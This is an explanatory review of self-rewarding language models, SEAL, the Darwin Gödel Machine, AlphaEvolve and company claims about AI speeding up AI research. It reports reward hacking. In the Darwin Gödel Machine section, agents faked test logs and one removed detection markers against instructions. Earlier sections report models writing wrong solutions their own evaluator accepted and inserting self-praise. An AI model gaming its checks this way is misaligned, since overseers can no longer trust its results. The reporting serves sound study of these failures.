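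Stronger support comes from researchers who rebuilt the method and corrected for length. They had to rebuild it because the original model was not available. In the Hugging Face discussion of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a co-author said that releasing models had become "way harder" for companies.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a team that again included Meta and New York University, also changed how the system picks its pairs. When several answers score similarly high, the system picks the shortest as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the loser. Answer length then stayed at around 2,000 characters. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran the plain method on several models and used GPT-4o to judge the final results. All the win rates below include the length correction.

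| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding with a trained judge | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-rewarding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |

Length alone cannot explain these gains of 10 to 14 points, so the method does improve answers to open-ended requests, at least as judged by strong models. It works better on larger models. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured a rise from 20.0% to 35.6% for a 70B model but only from 3.0% to 3.4% for a 3B one. Little of the improvement carried over to questions with definite answers. The 8B model's score on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0%.

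### What happens with more rounds

Yuan and colleagues wrote that the effect "likely saturates in real-world settings". In the table above, plain self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in its fourth round on Llama-3-8B.

Wang, Wang and colleagues traced the slowdown to the pairs of answers. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the difference in quality between winner and loser shrank ninefold over the rounds. DPO learns from that difference, and when the two answers are nearly the same, the push towards one almost cancels the push away from the other. The researchers therefore took losing answers from the original model where those were worse, and winning answers from a temporary, further-trained model where those were better. Two rounds of this raised the 8B model's corrected win rate to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four ordinary rounds with a similar amount of computing.

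Accuracy can also fall with further rounds instead of levelling off. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 for five rounds and tested it on five sets of questions with known answers. Its average accuracy started at 80.2%, peaked at 81.0% after one round and ended at 68.6%. On GSM8K, it fell from 78.4% to 59.3%. A weaker model, Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in only two rounds.

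The model in this experiment picked whichever answer its training had made more probable, instead of writing scores. Wang, He and colleagues chose this method because models of that size are poor at grading in writing, and performance began to fall in the first round with written scores. The result is little evidence of how a 70B grader would perform, but it shows that a loop can keep running long after it has stopped improving the model.

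To fix this, they compared each model's ranking of the answers with the previous model's and trained less confidently when the two disagreed. Accuracy then peaked at 83.7% and was still 82.7% after the fifth round.

### Better judges and checkable answers

If poor grading limits improvement, training the judge is an obvious next step. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also acts as a "meta-judge". It writes 11 gradings of an answer, compares them in pairs, and trains on the better and worse gradings. According to the abstract, the corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Of those 16.5 points, about 2.6 came from initial training on human-ranked examples, 10 from ordinary self-rewarding with the length rule, and 4 from training the judge.

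The meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher scores, choosing the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge in the first two rounds only. On pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference, the final judge agreed with it 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 50% expected by chance.

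An outside judge can do better than self-grading, but a larger judge is not always better. Wang, Wang and colleagues got better results from a separate 13B judge than from self-grading, and about the same from a 6B one. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, a 34B reward model did worse than self-grading, perhaps because it favoured long answers. In *CREAM*, an outside reward model with access to the correct answers raised Llama-2 from 49.4% to 59.4% over two rounds, while the self-grading version fell 9 points.

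*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions of self-grading perform poorly in mathematics. It has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

Some theory now explains why self-rewarding can work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for the iterative method when the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to an answer. Such rewards, like majority votes, draw out what the model can already do, an effect that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls "sharpening." Unlike a written grade, however, log-probability has no built-in preference for longer answers, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Guarantees about this reward therefore do not cover a judge that prefers longer answers.

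In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model is rewarded when an evaluator answers "Yes" to questions about its solution. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy first rose and then fell sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would accept. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

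*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model raised its scores by inserting praise of itself into its predictions. The developers made part of the reward depend on a fixed rule that checks correctness and is unaffected by praise.

Fiction has no correct answer for a rule to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a 4B model trained directly on its own grades began putting stray symbols into its stories, and its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. A version that compared stories in pairs and followed a planned curriculum lowered that score to 7.5.

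## Systems that rewrite their own training data or code

In the training loops described so far, people decided how a model's output would become training data. Two systems from 2025 left more of the work to the AI. SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a language model write the material for its own fine-tuning. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic partners, has a coding agent edit the program that runs it. Both became known as AI that rewrites itself.

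VentureBeat wrote in its first headline about SEAL that MIT's framework "lets models teach themselves", and in a later one that "self-improving language models are becoming reality". The newsletter Natural 20 wrote that MIT's new AI "REWRITES ITSELF", and another newsletter, *Self-Learning AI Is Here*, asked whether these were "the early flickers of an exponential intelligence explosion". A marketing entrepreneur wrote on X, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that MIT had built an AI that "can rewrite its own code to get smarter".

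In SEAL, the model writes either sentences to train on or a short list of training settings. It doesn't rewrite any code, and a program that people wrote does the rest. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares the model's writing to a student making study sheets. It also quotes Adam Zweiger, one of the two lead researchers, who said that fully deployed self-adapting models "are still far off".

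### SEAL's two loops

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call whatever the model writes for its own training a "self-edit". In their main experiment, the aim is to get the facts in a passage into the weights, so that the model can answer questions without having the passage in its prompt. An inner loop tries out one self-edit:

1. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it.
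2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on this material.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.

An outer loop then trains the model to write better self-edits:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop scores them all.
2. The system keeps the best self-edit for each passage.
3. It fine-tunes the original model on those 50 examples, and the next round starts from the result.

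In symbols, with θ for the weights, C for the passage and SE for the self-edit:

SE = M(C; θ)

θ′ = fine-tune(θ, SE)

reward = accuracy of θ′ on questions about C

Training uses the copy θ′ only to produce a score. The model carries its improved skill at writing self-edits into the next round. This is recursive in a way that PaLM's training on its own answers was not, because each round makes the model better at producing material that improves it. The method for updating the weights from that material stays the same throughout. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind many of the label-free methods described earlier, but found the training unstable and settled on keeping the best examples.

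*Self-Learning AI Is Here* said that the AI improves "without human intervention", but the reward depends on questions and answers that people wrote for SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset that also supplies the passages. Once trained, the model can write self-edits for a new passage without any questions, but the outer loop can't run on text that lacks them. Zweiger and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a model might one day write the questions too.

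### What SEAL gained in recall

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one version of the test, the model learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 in a single training run. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
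| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The rise from 33.5% to 47.0% is 13.5 percentage points. The post on X called it a 40% boost, which is the relative gain. MIT News wrote that accuracy improved "by nearly 15 percent", which seems to mean the 14.3 points between SEAL and the model with no extra training. Of the 13.5 points, 6.2 came from having the model write statements at all and 7.3 from the outer loop.

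SEAL's best-known result is that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote better training data for itself than GPT-4.1 did. The lead was 0.7 points with one passage at a time, or about seven questions out of 974. With 200 passages, the lead was a more convincing 4.4 points, but the untrained Qwen model's statements already beat GPT-4.1's by 1.6 points, so the outer loop does not account for the whole lead.

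The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the reinforcement learning. The main results come from a prompt asking for "a list of implications" of the passage. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues report what happened with four other prompts, learning one passage at a time:

| Prompt for the self-edit | Before the outer loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
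| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did with the original prompt. Self-Refine's word-list task had the same weakness, since a clearer first instruction beat the elaborate method. SEAL has stronger evidence than Self-Refine, because its outer loop improved the result with every prompt. The appendix gives these gains as roughly 6 to 11 points, though the table shows only 2.5 for the "long list" prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote its statements from the original short prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with a better one.

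### Eight puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. Here the self-edit is a set of training choices. The model makes four yes-or-no choices about extra practice examples, such as rotated or resized copies of the grids. It also chooses the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to learn from all the text or only the answers. The system fine-tunes the model with those settings and checks whether it can then solve the puzzle.

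MIT News reported that SEAL raised the success rate on some skill-learning tasks by more than 50 percent. The rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, or 52.5 percentage points. The model wrote five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before reinforcement learning.

Zweiger and colleagues chose those eight puzzles, and 11 others for training, because the small Llama model they used could solve them with the best settings people had already found. They acknowledge this and explain that most ARC puzzles are too hard for a model of that size. The 72.5% therefore doesn't estimate what share of all ARC puzzles SEAL could solve. The settings chosen by people scored 100% on the eight because the researchers had selected only puzzles that those settings could solve. Since one group of settings works for all of these puzzles, a model could reach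 a high score by learning to choose roughly the same settings each time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose workable training settings, but it provides little evidence that the model adapts its choice to the puzzle.

### Forgetting and cost

Another post that VentureBeat quotes hailed SEAL as "the end of the frozen-weights era". A model that keeps updating its weights has to retain what it learned before, so Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updated the weights after each one, and retested the model on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and the problem is much older than language models. Jyothish Pari, the other lead researcher, told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less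 forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. He cited separate research, which he thought could lead to new variants of SEAL.

Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because the system has to fine-tune and test a whole model to get one score, whereas checking a mathematics answer takes almost no time. One round of the outer loop needs 750 trials (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions per self-edit), which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. That is practical for a 7B model, but larger models need more computation.

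Accuracy improved less with each round after the second, but Pari told VentureBeat that more computing might bring further gains. He said larger models were better at writing self-edits in the expanded paper's experiments. He also said that the team had not tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new domains or model architectures, and that SEAL "requires much more testing".

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), shows how far SEAL is from the headlines. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its weights, its scaffold or how it produces answers. But the follow-up explains that both it and SEAL let the model write only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

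### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits an agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine does rewrite code. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark that tests whether an agent's changes to its code helped.

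The system keeps an archive of agents, which at the start contains only one. Each iteration produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes that improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
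4. The new agent attempts up to 200 benchmark tasks, starting with ten easy checks and continuing only if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050, and one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047. The system is almost as likely to try an unexplored weak agent as a strong one it has already used many times. Trying weak agents can help because a change may lower the score at first and prove useful later. The line of descent leading to the best agent on SWE-bench includes two such dips.

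The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, but could view or replace only whole files. Its descendants gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text. They also began to write several solutions, use a model to pick the best one, and take earlier failed attempts into account.

### Scores, tasks and what they cost

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. Sakana AI reported in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that 80 iterations had raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% and the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, mostly because testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5.

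The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which reduces the gain from 24 points to 16.5. Some of the drop probably occurred because picking the highest scorer among many agents favors lucky ones. Sakana AI used the lower, more reliable figure. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% may be somewhat high for the same reason, because it comes from tasks the system used during the search.

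Zhang and colleagues report that the improved agents also cost more to run than the first one, although the most expensive agents were not always the best. An agent can write several solutions and pick one, a technique that raised scores long before anyone let an agent edit itself. The researchers didn't compare the first and final agents using the same amount of computing per task.

They did run controls that removed parts of the system. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version's best agent solved on the smaller Polyglot sample.

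| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 | – |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 | $22,000 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 | $10,000 |
| No archive, only the latest agent kept | 23.0 | 14.0 | $10,000 |
| Highest-scoring agent always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | not reported |

The third row is the most informative about recursion because the agents being modified improved, but the agent modifying them never did. That version still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* reuses the headline of Matthew Hutson's article for IEEE Spectrum, in which he wrote that the agents'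 improvements compounded "as they improved themselves at improving themselves". The third row's results support him, but most of the gain did not depend on compounding.

The full system also had twice the budget. All versions ran for 80 iterations, and the full system probably cost more because more of its agents worked well enough to reach the expensive tests. About 51% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the first two controls. A larger budget might not have helped the version with a fixed modifier much, since its progress slowed early. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was not due to chance. They report no repeat runs for the controls.

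The archive mattered even more. In the version without it, each new agent replaced the previous one, so a bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next edit. That version gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Moving a scaffold to another model requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues tested their two best agents on models and benchmarks they had not used to select those agents.

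| Best agent from | New test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The agent developed on SWE-bench showed a larger gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search, and it did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. These results are good evidence that its new tools were useful beyond the benchmark they were developed on.

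The agent from Polyglot transferred poorly, gaining about one point with either Claude model. Gains this small hardly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that these results, too, suggest improvements that generalise across models. Most likely, the search had found ways around weaknesses that the Claude models didn't share with o3-mini, the model used in the Polyglot tests. The starting agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini. Changing the model therefore raised the score slightly more than 80 iterations of self-modification did.

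### Whether a better scaffold is self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold improved, but the weights of its language models never changed. A Slashdot commenter complained that "the LLM never improves" and concluded that the system was hype.

The complaint is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People who use AI to write software use an agent, and a better scaffold makes the agent better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference between two scaffolds was 40 points. This is self-improvement by the definition in the first section, and it is partly recursive because the improved agent also makes the next change. Sakana AI's phrase "rewriting its own code" is fair as long as readers understand that the code is the agent's Python program. Readers who take "AI" to mean the language model, as much of the public probably does, will get the wrong idea.

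Several parts of the improver never changed. A fixed model from another company, o1, chose what to improve, which was the most research-like step. People wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit them. Zhang and colleagues left both the search rules and the training of the underlying model to future work, and they acknowledge that this model limits what the system can achieve. On SWE-bench, their best agent did about as well as the best openly available agent whose results others had checked, and worse than the best closed agents.

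The argument for recursion also assumes, as the researchers state, that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both tasks involve coding, but it is less plausible for the Polyglot experiment, where o3-mini earned the scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the modifications.

Selecting by score can also reward agents for evading the scoring program. Sakana AI found cases where an agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it never ran, then later read the log and treated the tests as passed. The researchers then had the system try to reduce this behaviour and scored the results. Many of the changes helped, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fake tool use, against its instructions. The researchers caught it by reading the archive's record of changes.

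### AlphaEvolve and a saving of 1%

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced output that improved the training of the model behind it, but it doesn't edit its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which the system keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve's programs are solutions to a problem someone has set, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's are the agents themselves.

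One of the problems Google gave AlphaEvolve was to speed up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that powers the system. In its 2025 technical report, Google DeepMind gave an average speed-up of 23% for that calculation and a 1% reduction in Gemini's total training time. The reduction in total time is much smaller because the calculation is only a small part of the training.

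The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50%, while AlphaEvolve's gain was 1%, but the two systems had very different starting points. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an agent that its makers had deliberately kept simple. AlphaEvolve improved code that Google's engineers had already optimised for one of the most expensive computing jobs in the world. If a training run cost $100 million, a 1% gain would save $1 million.

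AlphaEvolve's feedback loop is also weak. Faster training doesn't by itself make Gemini better at finding the next speedup, though Google could use the saved time to train a better model. Even if every later round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

People also do more of the work than the word "evolve" suggests. The user describes the problem, writes a first program and normally supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. Much of the skill lies in specifying what counts as success, because an evaluator with a gap gives high scores to programs that exploit it.

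### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have since worked on the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that stayed fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search chooses parent agents. The original uses an agent's own score, while the Huxley version uses a measure based on the agent's clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, because an agent that scores well can still produce poor offspring. The Decoder reported that the system beat earlier methods on Polyglot with two to six times less computing, and that the gain came from the agent's design rather than a stronger language model. The site called it a step towards a true Gödel machine, but not yet one.

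Live-SWE-Agent, a 2025 system that the same survey covers, builds and changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. This avoids the long search, in which dozens of agents are tested in advance.

*Hyperagents* (2026) argues that getting better at a task does not always make an agent better at modifying itself. It may when the task is coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing essays, for example, does not get better at editing its own program. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the changes that produce the next version. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including the part that determines how it makes edits.

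Hyperagents comes closest of the systems in this section to the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, because its improver can change too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits both Hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, with gains across different domains. However, an improver that can change is not necessarily better than a fixed one. To show that recursion helps, an experiment needs a control like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, in which the same system searches for just as long with its improver frozen.

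The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the other fixed part, the evaluator. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents and evaluators develop together, each helping to improve the other. Once agents have mastered a benchmark, it can't guide further improvement, but an evaluator that gets harder might. The drawback is that scores can rise while the work gets worse, as with models that grade their own training data. A changing evaluator makes a higher score harder to interpret, so progress has to be confirmed on a separate test that stays the same. The research team calls its work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how much the approach can achieve.

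A system that edited its scaffold and retrained its model would combine SEAL's approach with the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* includes this combination in its broad definition of a self-edit, but notes that there are so many possible changes that they are hard to generate and test. The tests are also expensive. Running a new scaffold on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues $350, and evaluating a change to how a large model is trained can require a training run.

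Sakana AI is now pursuing that goal. Riethmüller reports in *AIs that program themselves* that the company has founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, with a four-phase programme that covers model architecture, training and evaluation and ultimately aims for fully autonomous AI research.

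## AI companies' claims that their models help build their successors

By mid-2025, AI companies were saying that whole laboratories were using their models to build better ones, a broader claim than those in the papers on SEAL or the Darwin Gödel Machine. On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a public letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no figure and named no system, so he could have meant a training method, a search for faster code, or engineers using a coding assistant.

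In February 2026, OpenAI described its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI was more specific than Zuckerberg had been in his letter, saying that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. "Creating itself" therefore meant that early versions helped engineers finish the model, not that a model designed its successor. OpenAI published benchmark scores for the finished model, but no measurement of how much time the early versions saved.

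Some reporters were already using one term for several projects. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, written after the World Economic Forum in January 2026, applies "recursive self-improvement" to models that keep learning after release, which Google was exploring. It also mentions OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would build a different model rather than change itself.

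### What the 80% counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Jack Clark, whose newsletter had announced "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)" in 2022, wrote the report with Marina Favaro. They said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

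The figure is Claude's share of the lines that went into production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other software generates automatically. Its executives' estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experiments. Neither figure measures the time people spent giving instructions and reviewing the results, or how much the code helped the next model.

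*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shortened this to "80 percent of Anthropic's code is authored by Claude", omitting that the figure covers only merged code. The article also included doubts from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who pointed to shortages of data and computing, and from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's post along with sincere belief. It quoted OpenAI as also seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". OpenAI's sentence contains no measurement, and "early signs" could cover anything from faster coding to a model that chooses its own experiments.

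Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is allocated. Citing the paper, the Associated Press reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising.

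In the AP story, Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay explained that some companies count any AI contribution to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that a version of it had been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought the companies were now much closer to large leaps. ABC News ran the story as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), with a headline adding that leading labs "say the scenario is near", though the text notes that Anthropic had not expressly said how close it was to full autonomy. Fortune ran the same reporting as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), under a headline about Aguirre's view that full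 autonomy is "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

### Code, tasks, research and capability

The share of code a model writes does not measure speed. A model could write nearly all of a company's code and still save little time if people had to spend hours specifying and checking it. The share also depends on how much code there is. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if Claude had taken over everything engineers used to write, that would be only an eighth of the 2026 amount, so most of Claude's code is in addition to what engineers wrote before.

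Anthropic reports that Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. Companies can choose their best examples, however, and some figures that seem to show how fast a model works measure something else. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a test where the model rewrites code that trains a small AI model. That figure is how much faster the rewritten code runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the same test. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

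The speed of research also depends on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had found in a 2025 experiment that open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed (METR 2026). *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from that spring, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and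 Anthropic at about 1.6 times, but did not account for Mythos Preview.

The extra work people do with AI can also be worth less than the work they did before, so a survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. For example, AI might let a researcher build a tool in an hour instead of a week, but the tool may be one that nobody would have spent a week on.

Growth in capability, or how quickly models improve, depends on research but also on the computing available for training and how hard the remaining problems are. A laboratory could do research twice as fast and still improve its models at the old rate if each advance took twice as much research.

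### How a tenfold speed-up in coding becomes a smaller one in research

This example uses an invented research project that takes 100 hours without AI. AI makes writing code ten times faster and changes nothing else, except in the last column, where the team also has twice as much code to review.

| Step | Before, hours | Faster coding | Faster coding, more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
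| Running experiments | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Choosing questions and reading results | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 74 |

The project goes 1.56 times as fast in the middle case and 1.35 times as fast in the last. Even if writing code took no time at all, the other steps would still take 60 hours, for a speed-up of 1.67. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

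Here p is the share of total time the step took before it was sped up, and s is how many times faster it has become. Anthropic cites the same law and says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same project. If code takes little effort to produce, they may change the project, for example by running many quick versions of an experiment instead of planning one carefully. A July analysis by METR (2026) allows for this. In its simplest version, research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

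Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and its result depends on how valuable the extra code is. If AI used twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase would be fourfold, and the researcher's gain would fall to 2. Some of the new code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

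software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If researchers become 2.8 times as productive but have no more computing, this formula gives 1.8 times as much progress. An eightfold increase in code therefore corresponds to less than twice as much research progress, and this estimate doesn't measure whether the models improve faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up an AI company's progress. Between 12 August and 29 October, a few METR researchers, together working the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, studied the company from inside. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, though Lorica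 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on this scale since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates, where 1 is the earlier pace:

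| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as much in a year as they would have at the earlier rate, which does not mean the models became twice as capable. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an AP report, summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which a reader would reasonably take to cover everything the systems do.

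The 1.4 in the third row is well below the main estimate, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. He says that adding the recent internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

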